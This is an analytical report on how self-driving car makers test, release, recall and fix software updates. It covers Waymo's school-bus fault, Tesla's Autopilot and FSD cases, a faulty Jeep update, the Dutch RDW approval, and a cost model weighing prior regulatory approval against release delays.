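Since no test programme is complete, careful companies also limit how many people a new version can harm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a limited release after silent running, and full release only once the company has tested its monitoring and its rollback to the previous version. At Waymo, according to Favarò and colleagues, the board that approves a release also sets the pace of its rollout in each city and caps the miles. Engineers watch the first cars closely to see whether they perform as predicted.

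A staged release, which sends an update to a small part of the fleet first, can catch common faults before most cars have the update, but it does little about rare ones beyond delaying them. One per cent of a fleet that drives 3.9 million miles a week covers 39,000 miles a week. If a fault causes an incident every 100,000 miles, the chance of seeing at least one in the first week is about 32 per cent. At 10 per cent of the fleet, it is 98 per cent. A fault that causes an incident every 2 million miles would take about a year to appear in the 1 per cent group, and no company waits that long.

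One research proposal, which Salako and Muhammad summarise, uses the safe miles driven in each stage of a release to calculate how much driving the next stage may allow. The pace of release then depends on evidence instead of a fixed schedule, though the early stages would be slow for a company that releases every month.

The value of monitoring as evidence depends on the quality of the logs. A safety monitor in a car can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. Salako and Muhammad show that when a log records failures without their type, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The logs should also identify the software version, so that assessors can tell which release made things worse.

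Rollback works best in the first days after release. It also brings back whatever fault the update corrected, so the company may have to choose between two dangers. After several more releases there may be no good version to return to, because the last one without the new fault also lacks every later correction.

### Standards for a safety case that changes

UN rules for automated driving will require manufacturers to keep a safety case up to date. The technical standards give them some guidance on how to do this.

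| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| ISO 24089 | Planning, packaging and distributing vehicle software updates |
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Safety of automated driving systems, including monitoring after release |
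| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products |

None of these sets a crash or error rate that a new version must meet. A perfectly managed release of a bad driving model could satisfy ISO 24089. UL 4600 comes closest to addressing the difficulty with updates. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that UL 4600 treats a safety argument as valid only if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on objective data. After retraining, the old test results are still accurate for the earlier version, but they may no longer support claims about the car on the road.

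Under ISO/PAS 8800, companies consider how operating conditions might undermine their safety arguments, according to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025). The paper treats a safety case as a document that has to show the product will stay safe over future releases. One tool for this is the safety performance indicator, a measurement attached to a specific claim. If a company claims that its cars give way at unlit crossings, it might count how often they brake hard there and re-examine the claim when the count passes a limit.

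*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a template for systems that change continually, in which the company uses regression tests, indicators and records traceable to earlier versions to argue that the new version is at least as safe as the last. This is practical for frequent releases, but like a medical change plan, it also needs a fixed minimum score.

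Updating a safety case takes considerable work. The one in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) may have more than 150 parts, and the framework generates the diagrams automatically from spreadsheet templates. A company that revises such a document every month will automate as much as it can, and it may keep the text current without anyone rethinking the argument.

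### Can a company judge its own update?

In most of these methods, the company chooses the scenes, sets the pass marks and decides whether the new version has passed. Favarò and colleagues publish Waymo's criteria but not its targets, so an outsider cannot tell whether a version passed comfortably or narrowly. They say that industry and regulators will have to agree on which measurements to use, and then on minimum benchmarks. One person Song and colleagues interviewed complained that developers rarely share comparable results or test procedures. Others acknowledged that time and money affect how much testing they do. The researchers interviewed only nine people and found seven of them through their own contacts, but few companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate these problems.

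Waymo's safety board sets the targets before each evaluation, and a single event can stop a release, which has happened. The team that writes the safety case is separate from the engineers whose methods it examines. Waymo also uses an automated critic, partly so that the driving model does not grade "its own homework", as the company puts it. But Waymo built both the critic and the driving model and may well have trained them on similar data, so they could miss the same problems.

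Waymo also hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, to audit its safety case programme (Waymo, 2025). The auditors reviewed policy documents, interviewed staff and found that the programme met industry guidance and an international standard for assurance. Waymo announced this in November 2025, the same month it was correcting the school-bus fault. The audit result is compatible with the fault because the auditors examined how Waymo manages its safety case, not whether a particular release drove safely.

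The best argument for company self-assessment is the crash record. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles on a succession of software versions, with far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and outside researchers have broadly confirmed the advantage for ordinary crashes. The record is little evidence about any one version, but it is good evidence that Waymo's way of approving releases has worked on the whole. It is weaker evidence when the method changes, such as when the company replaces several small models with one large one. Companies without such a record cannot make this argument.

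An outside reviewer could not match Waymo's simulation budget, but would not need to. It could keep a few hundred scenes that the company has never seen, run each release on them and require an explanation for every scene that the previous version handled better. The reviewer would have to replace the scenes regularly, because the company would soon work out their contents from the failures it had to explain. Cars with different sensors would also need different recordings, so a regulator could run the scheme more easily in simulation than on real data.

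## Fixes that failed and updates that caused harm

Companies don't need approval from any American authority before releasing an update, so the best-documented failures all involve software they released on their own judgement. For each case, it is useful to ask whether a reviewer with the power to hold the software back would have found the problem.

### Waymo's school-bus fix

Waymo had sent its August 2025 release to most of its robotaxis by mid-September. In the first known school-bus fault, on 22 September, one of them slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on. This is probably the same incident as one in Atlanta that day, in which a Waymo car stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to children who were getting off. A news report about the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17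 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been other such incidents.

Waymo's engineers had meanwhile noticed that their cars were passing school buses more often, and they traced the rise to the new release. On 30 October a company committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release, and the cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December Waymo's safety board compared the problem with how often human drivers pass school buses and decided on a recall, according to the report the company filed with NHTSA eight days later.

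Waymo told the Austin, Texas, school district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In a later letter, the district said Waymo cars had illegally passed its school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 times a week. Five of those passes came after Waymo's assurance. In one, the car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

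The assurance was premature, because 5 November was only the first day of a release that took until the 17th. Some of the five cars may still have been running the old software. The 12 citations Waymo linked to the fault all dated from 14 November or earlier, so in December the company had reason to believe the fix had worked. It said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers and refused the district's request to keep them away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

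NHTSA knew less than Waymo about the fix. A week after the last car had received it, Topka (2025) was still asking, in an NHTSA email to Waymo titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether an appropriate fix existed.

The violations continued, and Austin had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That was five more in about seven weeks, of which the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays took up perhaps three. The earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about six in the remaining four weeks. These numbers are too small to establish that the fix did nothing, but they give little sign that it did much in Austin.

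### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of the January violations had a cause that the November software could not have corrected. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on a wide road in Austin with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

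The driving system had behaved correctly up to that point, and its uncertainty was about the right thing. A person viewing the scene from another state made the mistake. Five ordinary drivers also passed the bus while it was loading, one of them directly behind the Waymo car, and nobody was hurt.

Waymo's recall report had defined the defect narrowly, as the software wrongly determining that the car was in the way. A car that moves off because an agent has misread a picture breaks the same law and puts the same children at risk, but it falls outside that definition. This may partly explain why Waymo's report listed 12 citations while Austin's letter listed 19 violations. Another possible reason is that not every violation led to a citation.

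### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, and that the agency would look for their causes, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

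Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. It also said that it welcomed further discussion of how recall procedures should treat driving software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

A recall query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). The public summary lists eight citations from Austin, far fewer than the district's count.

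Without the total, "most came after the fix" is weaker evidence than it sounds. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and many more school weeks have followed. If Waymo's cars had passed ten buses a week for those nine weeks and four a week for the next thirty weeks of term, there would have been 90 incidents before the fix and 120 after it, even though the weekly rate had fallen by 60 per cent. A growing fleet and more watchful school districts would also raise the later count.

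A lower rate may still not be good enough, because the law requires every driver to stop and the recall was supposed to remove a defect. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Koopman similarly objected to Waymo's talk of "material improvement", which he thought was easy to achieve from a very poor starting point. Waymo's comparison with human drivers is not very reassuring either, given how the other drivers in Austin behaved on 12 January. The comparison has some merit, because a robotaxi that passes fewer stopped buses than the driver it replaces does reduce the danger. But thousands of cars run the same software, and a company that finds a fault in it can correct them all, which no one can do for human drivers.

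Waymo's statement about citations is better evidence than it may seem, because the period since March includes the first months of the 2026 school year, and the same months of 2025 produced most of Austin's 19 violations. However, the period also includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to notice the violation and pursue it. If the improvement is real, later changes may have contributed to it, since citations seem to have continued for up to four months after the recall's November update, which Waymo had credited with the improvement.

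### Would a reviewer have stopped the November fix?

Prior approval would have been more likely to catch the problem in the fix than in the release that caused it. Nobody had a particular reason to test school buses in August, but by November everyone concerned knew what the dangerous scene looked like. A reviewer could have asked Waymo to run the new software on every recorded pass of a school bus and on variations of each.

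The software might well have passed review. Waymo had tested the fix before sending it out, and the car in the NTSB's account did stop. To catch the January failure, the reviewer would have had to test the remote staff too, for example by sending them pictures of stopped buses and counting the wrong answers. A regulator that approves software might not think to do that. UN Regulation 156, for instance, covers how updates are prepared and installed, and would give an authority no obvious reason to examine a support centre in Michigan.

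The school district's proposal suited the situation better than approval would have. The district wanted Waymo to stay away during the hours when children were boarding buses until the company could show that its cars obeyed the law. Waymo could then have sent the fix immediately, and a failure would have mattered less while the company gathered evidence. Waymo would have lost some morning and afternoon fares. The main difficulty is deciding what would have counted as enough evidence, because cars that keep away from school buses generate none. Waymo could have gathered some by using safety drivers on those routes for a few weeks.

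### Autopilot and a remedy that drivers could reverse

Tesla's Autopilot recall had a different problem, which was that drivers could undo part of the remedy. Tesla filed the recall in December 2023 for 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all the cars it had sold in the United States. NHTSA was concerned that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, did too little to keep drivers paying attention. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but agreed to send an update. The update made warnings more prominent, made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off, and added checks when drivers used it away from the motorways it was designed for. It could also suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

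In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation that had led to the recall, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. At the same time it opened a recall query into the remedy, citing crashes in cars that already had the new software and early results from its own tests of updated cars. It soon put the number of crashes in updated cars at 20.

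The agency also noted Tesla's statement that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had since released further updates that seemed to address the same concerns, but had not made them part of the recall. The query was still open in late 2025, about eighteen months after it began.

Twenty crashes among two million cars do not establish much about the update, since drivers also crash in cars whose warnings work perfectly. To compare crash rates, NHTSA would need to know how far people drove with Autosteer on before and after the update. A clearer weakness is that part of the remedy is optional. Recall statistics count the cars that have installed the new software, so a fleet can reach 100 per cent even if many drivers have switched the protective setting off or never switched it on.

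Prior approval would more plausibly have helped here than in the other cases. A reviewer could have read the description of the update, seen that a driver could reverse part of it, and asked why, without having to predict how a neural network would behave in an unusual scene. A tester could also have checked for the original weakness before sale by turning on Autosteer, looking away, and timing how long the system took to give a warning.

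This argument has limits, because a reviewer needs a standard to apply and the United States has none for how closely a driver must attend to an assisted car. It is also easier to test whether warnings appear than whether they keep a bored driver's attention for an hour. Even so, for any remedy that depends on drivers, an authority could require the maker to make the safer setting the default and report how many cars still have it on after six months.

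### Tesla's October 2021 release

Sometimes an update creates a new danger. On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta, a test version of its most advanced driver assistance, to owners in an early-access programme. Within hours, some of them reported false collision warnings or hard braking for no reason.

Tesla told NHTSA in its recall report that the problem began when two chips in the car's computer lost contact with each other as the car woke from a low-power state. The neural networks running on one of the chips then worked less consistently and could misjudge the speed of nearby vehicles. When this made a collision seem imminent, the car set off the collision warning or the emergency brake.

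Tesla switched off both functions on affected cars, returned them to the previous software version, and began sending corrected software on 25 October. By 29 October, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had received the fix. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. It also filed a recall. Earlier that month, NHTSA had criticised the company for not filing one after its September update.

An approval authority would probably have missed this fault. It depended on how the car had been parked and woken, and test organisations normally assess steering and braking on a car that is already awake and moving. Elon Musk said at the time that Tesla had a public beta because it could not test every hardware configuration under all conditions internally. That is a fair description of testing, but it also means that Tesla's customers, and the drivers behind them, carried the risk of the test.

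The harm stayed small because the release was small and the fault was obvious. Owners notice at once when their car brakes sharply on an empty road, and 11,704 enthusiasts made enough complaints in a day to reveal the pattern. Staged release and rollback worked as intended here. They would have worked much less well for Waymo's school-bus fault, which appeared only when a car met a stopped bus and which passengers were unlikely to report.

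Tesla's first response briefly left some cars without automatic emergency braking, because the company judged that false braking was worse than no automatic braking. That judgment was probably right, but a driver who relied on the function may not have known it was off.

### Jeep's weekend update

Over the weekend of 11 October 2025, owners of plug-in hybrid Jeeps reported that their vehicles had lost drive power after an over-the-air update. Some said the failure came some time after the software installed, while they were driving, and a few said it happened at motorway speed. Stellantis, which owns Jeep, withdrew the update and sent a corrected version.

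Press reports at the time described the update as one for Uconnect, Jeep's infotainment and communications system. If so, a change to one part of the car disabled another, in conventional software with no driving model. The case would also show a weakness in relying on carmakers to classify their own updates. Under Regulation 156, a carmaker would probably conclude that an infotainment update did not affect any approval, and would release it without contacting an authority. Requiring prior approval for updates that touch an approved system would therefore not have stopped this one.

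China's rules would have required a filing, but a filing describes what the maker believes it has changed. If the maker had reported an infotainment update, the authority would have had no more reason than the maker to suspect that the update affected the powertrain.

The most relevant rule, in Regulation 156, requires the manufacturer to assess whether an update affects any other system needed for the car's safe and continued operation. On paper, this covers the Jeep fault exactly. But an engineer would have to know that the two systems can interfere, and a company that knew this would presumably have prevented it. Driving a few hundred updated company cars for several days before the wider release would have been a better safeguard, particularly against a fault that appears only when the car is moving. Avoiding a release just before a weekend, when dealers are closed and fewer engineers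 are at work, would also have been a better safeguard.

### Closed ramps in 2026

In *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, Miller (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. The weakness could have existed since the cars began using freeways and come to light only as they drove more miles on them, in which case a software update did not introduce it.

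The case still bears on prior approval for the Californian cars, because extending driverless service to freeways requires the state's permission. A closed ramp is a temporary condition on an approved road, and a permit is unlikely to cover how a car interprets a line of cones. To prevent these incidents, a reviewer would have had to ask specifically about roadworks. That is a fairly obvious question for freeway driving, more so than the link between a traffic prediction model and a school bus.

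### Which check fits which failure

| Case | What went wrong | Would prior approval plausibly have helped? | More suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, August 2025 release | New fault at stopped school buses | Only if the reviewer had tested that scene | Separate pass marks for rare, dangerous scenes |
| Waymo, November 2025 fix | Violations continued, at least one through human error | Perhaps, if the review had included remote staff | Counting every violation after the fix, whatever its cause |
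| Tesla Autopilot, December 2023 | Drivers could reverse part of the remedy | Probably | Safer setting as the default, with reports on its use |
| Tesla, October 2021 release | New fault caused false braking | Unlikely | Small first release and quick rollback |
| Jeep, October 2025 | Loss of drive power | Unlikely, as the update would probably not have needed approval | Several days' driving in company cars before release |
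| Waymo, June 2026 recall | Cars entered freeway construction sites | Perhaps, if the reviewer had asked about roadworks | Test scenes with temporary closures |

When a fix misses part of the problem, testing the corrected code more thoroughly may not help much, because the remaining incidents have other causes. Waymo and NHTSA would have learned more by choosing a measure before the release, such as illegal passes per thousand encounters with stopped school buses, and publishing it monthly afterwards. Waymo's cars record their surroundings, so the company can probably count both encounters and violations. The published rate would also have settled most of the argument over whether the later incidents mean the fix failed.

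A new fault is harder to anticipate, and the best protection depends on how easy the fault is to notice. Drivers noticed the Tesla and Jeep faults almost immediately, so releasing each update to a small group of cars first would have been enough to contain them. Someone had to look for the school-bus fault. Waymo's monitoring detected the first case in September, but the correction started to reach cars only six weeks later.

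### Failures that reach the record

These cases are not a representative sample of updates, because a release that makes cars safer and breaks nothing leaves no recall report. Tesla owners, for example, have received a long series of releases that nobody had reason to investigate. Recall counts therefore do not measure how often updates go wrong. Chinese filings come closer to giving the total number of updates, because they cover ordinary updates as well as recalls. But an over-the-air recall may correct a fault the car was built with, so even these filings do not show how many faults updates introduced.

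The record is also more likely to include faults that somebody could see. Austin's school buses have stop-arm cameras, installed to catch ordinary drivers, and the district had staff who reviewed the footage and a reason to complain. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a news report. If the same release had made Waymo's cars slightly worse at giving way to cyclists, no cameras would have been in place to record it, and the next release might have fixed the fault before anyone outside the company knew of it.

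Faults that a company catches before release are even less visible. The day before Tesla sent out version 10.3, Musk said on Twitter that internal testers had found a regression in some left turns at traffic lights and that the company was delaying the release to fix it. Without that post, the public record of the release would contain only the fault that reached drivers. Updates refused by an approval authority are also hard to see. They cause no crashes, and neither the maker nor the authority has much reason to publicise them, so a list of American failures cannot show how many failures European or Chinese reviewers may have prevented.

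## Whether prior approval delays safety fixes

There is little public evidence of authorities refusing bad updates, and there may be even less of them delaying good fixes. American recall data provide a baseline because American carmakers need no federal permission to release a fix, so any delay there must have a cause other than prior approval.

### How quickly American fixes arrive

NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) covers about 4,500 vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025 and measures the time from the manufacturer's report to the final remedy.

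| Time until a remedy was available | Recalls | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 months | 3,587 (79%) | 78 million (53%) |
| 2 to 6 months | 697 (15%) | 39 million (26%) |
| 6 to 12 months | 211 (5%) | 25 million (17%) |
| More than a year | 41 (1%) | 6 million (4%) |

Most recalls had a remedy within 60 days, but the owners of nearly half the vehicles waited longer because the biggest recalls tend to be slow. NHTSA says manufacturers can take a long time to design, make or obtain the parts. In February 2026, more than 40 recalls still had no remedy more than 60 days after the report. Drivers can evidently wait months for a fix even in a country with no approval step.

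A software fix needs no parts, so it can go out before the recall report, as Rivian's did in 2025. Over-the-air remedies have also become a substantial part of the recall system, according to NHTSA's totals for recalls fixed wholly or partly that way.

| Recall year | Vehicles | Share of all recalled vehicles | Maker with the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,964,505 | 7% | Mercedes-Benz, 1.64 million |
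| 2022 | 5,226,126 | 17% | Tesla, 3.74 million |
| 2023 | 2,681,425 | 8% | Tesla, 2.57 million |
| 2024 | 6,789,628 | 23% | Tesla, 5.10 million |
| 2025 | 4,404,887 | 15% | Ford, 2.37 million |

The totals fluctuate because a few very large recalls dominate them. They also count a car once for every recall it is in. Tesla had sold only about two million cars in the country by the end of 2023, so its 5.10 million for 2024 must count many cars two or three times.

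Approving a fix quickly does little good if owners never get it. On average, makers repaired 73.4 per cent of the vehicles in each 2024 recall, up from 67.0 per cent for 2023. For recalls begun between 2012 and 2022, the rate weighted by size was 65.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's study for Congress. The sources for these figures give no separate rate for wireless fixes. Individual cases suggest it is very high, with both Rivian's 2025 recall and Tesla's October 2021 recall above 99 per cent.

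Wireless delivery explains only part of the difference between 99 and 73 per cent, because cars that can take such updates are mostly recent and owners of recent cars usually get recall work done. For vehicles up to three years old, the usual rate is around 87 per cent, so wireless delivery probably adds about 12 points for these cars, and more as they age. In older recalls, up to 30 per cent of the unrepaired vehicles change owner or address each year, so a letter may go to somebody who sold the car long ago, while an update goes directly to the car.

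By a rough estimate, a two-month approval delay would remove most of the advantage of fixing cars wirelessly. If makers recall 100 recent cars to workshops for a fault and 13 never come in, those 13 account for about 5,900 days of faulty driving over the fifteen months that NHTSA allows before it judges a recall's completion. If all 100 could have a wireless fix at once but an authority takes 60 days to approve it, the total is 6,000 days.

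### Tesla's supervised software in Europe

It is harder to establish whether European authorities take that long. The best-documented European case is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved on 10 April 2026. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla documented its compliance with more than 400 requirements under UN Regulation 171 and Article 39 exemptions. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law lets an authority provisionally approve new technology that existing rules do not accommodate. The RDW's approval was valid only in the Netherlands until other countries chose to recognise it.

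Tesla sent version 10.3 of its FSD beta to American drivers in October 2021, four and a half years before RDW approved FSD Supervised. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that the assessment took more than 18 months, about a third of that gap. UN Regulation 171 dates from 2024, so for most of the time before the assessment there was no UN rule for a system of this kind to meet. During the assessment, RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own over more than 3,000 hours and analysed data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving.

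Subtracting release dates does not give the lag for later versions. RDW warns that Tesla's American and European software differ in version and function and are not comparable one to one. A European car might receive a correction before, after or at the same time as an American car, under a different version number, and the public release notes would not show which.

The system's spread within Europe is easier to measure. Latvia became the tenth EU country to allow it in October. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, had been assessing it for Finnish conditions since at least June (Traficom, 2026). The agency recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November (EconoTimes, *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System*, 2026), exactly seven months after RDW granted it. EU member states may vote on an approval for the whole bloc on 15 December, according to a briefing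 by the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026).

All of these delays were to a feature. A Tesla in Helsinki was no more dangerous in October than in April, because it drove as it had before. The delay led to deaths only if the feature would have prevented some. RDW judges that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance and helps road safety when drivers use it properly, which implies a benefit but not a large one. By mid-June nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system available and without what RDW calls relevant incidents. The usual rule for a record with no incidents is to divide three by the distance, which here rules out only rates above one incident per 8 million kilometres. The drivers were also supervising the system. This evidence doesn't show whether Finland lost anything by waiting.

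### A safety change that went through RDW

In November 2026 a change that did affect safety went through the same authority. Tesla's software had let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent, or 75 km/h in a 50 zone. The update cuts the maximum to 10 per cent, or 55 km/h in the same zone, and resets the setting to zero each time the car starts. It also turns other speed functions off by default and renames the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

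RDW assessed the package and found no adverse or unexpected effect on how the system drives. According to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), RDW concluded that the original approval still covered the car under the same conditions, so it did not need to amend the approval. It then informed the nine other countries that rely on its decision, without having to obtain a separate approval from each.

This is close to what an efficient system would do with a safety improvement, but outsiders cannot tell whether the assessment took three days or three months. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) dates the sign-off to 3 November and reports that Tesla had requested the changes, but not when. RDW does not share details of pending applications, which it regards as commercially sensitive.

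It is also unclear whether Regulation 156 required Tesla to ask, since RDW found that the update left the approval intact. Tesla may have been uncertain, or it may have wanted the endorsement before the December vote. Germany had promised its support if Tesla changed the name and capped the margin at 10 per cent. If makers routinely seek approval that the rule does not require, their caution will have extended the duty without any amendment to the text.

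Prior approval also did not work especially well as a safety check in this episode. RDW had approved the 50 per cent margin in April after 18 months of work. Sweden, France, Germany and others then objected, and ETSC, which set out its legal complaint in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), asked the EU to reject two of the speed functions. Tesla seems to have responded more to the pending vote than to the original assessment. Governments used Tesla's wish to offer a feature in more countries as leverage over a setting they disliked, and the European Commission is still asking for further safety changes, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

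No published account of the Tesla approval describes a fix for a known danger that had to wait for RDW to sign off, the outcome critics of prior approval fear most. Such a delay could still have gone unreported because applications are confidential. A maker in the middle of a long approval also has little reason to complain publicly about a delayed fix, since it would have to describe the fault.

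### The cost of waiting and the cost of skipping review

Without a measured delay, one can still work out when a delay would be worth accepting. Suppose a maker has a fix ready for a fault that is causing harm now. Let h be the harm the fault does each day across the fleet, q the chance that the fix works, and D the number of days the review takes. Then

cost of waiting = q × h × D

Releasing the fix at once avoids that cost but risks a regression. Let p be the chance that the update introduces one, r the harm it does each day, T the number of days until someone notices it, and c the share of such faults that a review would have caught. Then

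cost of skipping review = c × p × r × T

Only the share c counts, because the faults that a reviewer would have missed reach the road either way.

This example measures harm in days of exposure to the present fault and assumes that the fix is certain to work. A 30-day review therefore adds 30 units of harm. If one update in twenty introduces a regression, review catches half of them, and released regressions are discovered after 14 days, the harm from skipping review depends on how severe a regression is. If a regression does ten times as much harm per day as the original fault, skipping review adds an expected 0.5 × 0.05 × 10 × 14 = 3.5 units, and the maker should clearly release the fix. If it does 200 times as much, skipping review adds 70 units, and the maker should wait. The two options are equal when a regression does about 86 times as much harm per day as the original fault.

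A ratio of 86 is plausible when the fault is small. Rivian's recall followed a single minor collision. If the old software was causing one such collision a month across the fleet, a 30-day review would have allowed about one more. An update that made the cars brake late on highways could easily do a hundred times as much damage. But if a fault disables cars at highway speed, h is so large that hardly any plausible regression could justify a month's wait.

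The result is just as sensitive to the other quantities. If a fix has only a 60 per cent chance of working, which is a fair allowance after Waymo's school-bus update, waiting costs 18 instead of 30. T matters even more. Strictly, it should run until the maker has corrected the regression, since cars go on misbehaving after somebody notices. The last car received the correction 89 days after Waymo's August 2025 release went out. Setting T to 89 with r = 10 raises the cost of skipping from 3.5 to about 22, which is not far below the 30 for waiting. But that assumes a reviewer would have caught half of such faults. If a reviewer would have caught only a tenth (c = 0.1), which is more plausible for the school-bus fault, the cost falls to about 4.5.

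The formula treats features differently from fixes without a special rule. When an update corrects nothing, h is zero, waiting does no harm, and any chance of catching a regression justifies some review. A maker that thinks a new feature prevents crashes can replace h with that daily benefit, but it should have evidence for the benefit.

### Switching the function off meanwhile

The maker can often disable the faulty function while the authority reviews the fix, so it doesn't have to choose between leaving a known fault in place and releasing an unreviewed fix. If doing without the function causes harm s per day, disabling it for a review of D days causes total harm s × D and keeps the benefit of the review.

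| Option, with h = 1 and D = 30 | Regression 10 times as harmful as the fault | Regression 200 times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for review, function on | 30 | 30 |
| Release the fix without review | 3.5 | 70 |
| Wait with a convenience function off (s = 0.1) | 3 | 3 |
| Wait with a protective function off (s = 3) | 90 | 90 |

For highway assistance, s is probably small, since drivers can do their own steering for a month. A few may drive worse without the system, but most cars don't have one. Switching it off is then the best option in both columns. Emergency braking is different, because a car that occasionally brakes unnecessarily may still be safer than one with no automatic braking. Tesla faced that trade-off with its October 2021 release.

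Robotaxi companies can do the equivalent by keeping their cars out of the places where the fault appears, as Austin's school district asked Waymo to do. This works only if the company knows where those places are. A company that has noticed more hard braking but has not found the cause cannot tell which function to disable.

Switching a function off is itself a software change, and it needs to be quicker than the fix it replaces. If the law requires the function, disabling it could put the car out of compliance with its approval. Regulators could prevent this by approving the disabled state together with the function, so that the maker can switch it off at any time and report afterwards. They would also need to say what evidence is enough to switch the function back on, which the new UN rule for automated driving does not specify.

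### What the two sides assume about the numbers

Much of the dispute over prior approval makes more sense as a disagreement over these quantities. Tesla has behaved as if it puts D and its own costs high and c low. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails obtained by Reuters, including one in which a Tesla employee told RDW in November 2024 that starting vehicle tests that month was "mission critical for our leadership". Tesla later argued that its own test reports should be enough without an inspector travelling to watch the tests, and RDW offered to monitor some of them remotely. Tesla also disputed a bill of €365,000 for five months of RDW's work, or about €73,000 a month.

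That is a small sum compared with the cost of developing driving software, and it paid for the assessment of a whole new system. A similar bill for each monthly release would be a greater burden, especially for smaller makers. Assessing every release would also be a poor use of the authority's staff if most releases change little.

The emails are also relevant to c, which depends on how closely the reviewer looks. When Tesla resisted a meeting about its over-the-air updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details" and did not question the quality of Tesla's process. The employee may just have been tactful, and RDW did test the driving system extensively. But the update process determines which later versions RDW will see, so a reviewer who trusts that process without checking it increases D without increasing c much.

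Six days after the Dutch regulator RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wrote to RDW that the system seemed to go beyond even a forthcoming, more permissive version of Regulation 171. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) also repeats its concern about systems that permit hands-off driving and start manoeuvres on their own. These objections are to software that works as its maker intended, so regression tests would not find the problem, and a fast release could spread it to cars across a whole continent in a week. If ETSC is right about the harm, it has good reason to prefer a slow decision. But its objections are to new functions, and they don't support delaying a correction that everyone agrees is needed.

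RDW has tried to reduce T. For now, it requires Tesla to report on the system's performance monthly instead of annually, as is usual. For a fault too subtle for drivers to notice, an outsider could then see the data within a month instead of a year. If a regression is 200 times as harmful as the original fault, cutting T from 14 days to 3 reduces the harm from skipping review from 70 to 15, so closer monitoring makes a faster release easier to defend. Monthly reports alone would not reveal a fault in three days. That requires cars to send automatic alerts to the maker, with a copy to the authority for serious problems.

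American regulators accept D = 0 and rely on recalls to limit T. For wireless fixes, NHTSA has so far shown interest only in changing how makers notify owners, which would not affect any quantity in the formula.

### Faster routes for urgent fixes

Other regimes have ways to shorten the delay for a fix. China lets makers use the recall procedure for urgent defects, and the FDA needs no new clearance for a patch that only restores a medical device to its approved specification. The UN group responsible for Regulation 156 may also consider categories of update.

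For now, RDW's handling of the speed change is a usable model. The authority examined the change, recorded that the approval still applied, and told the other countries, without issuing an extension. A rule could set a deadline for such assessments, after which the maker may release the fix unless the authority has objected.

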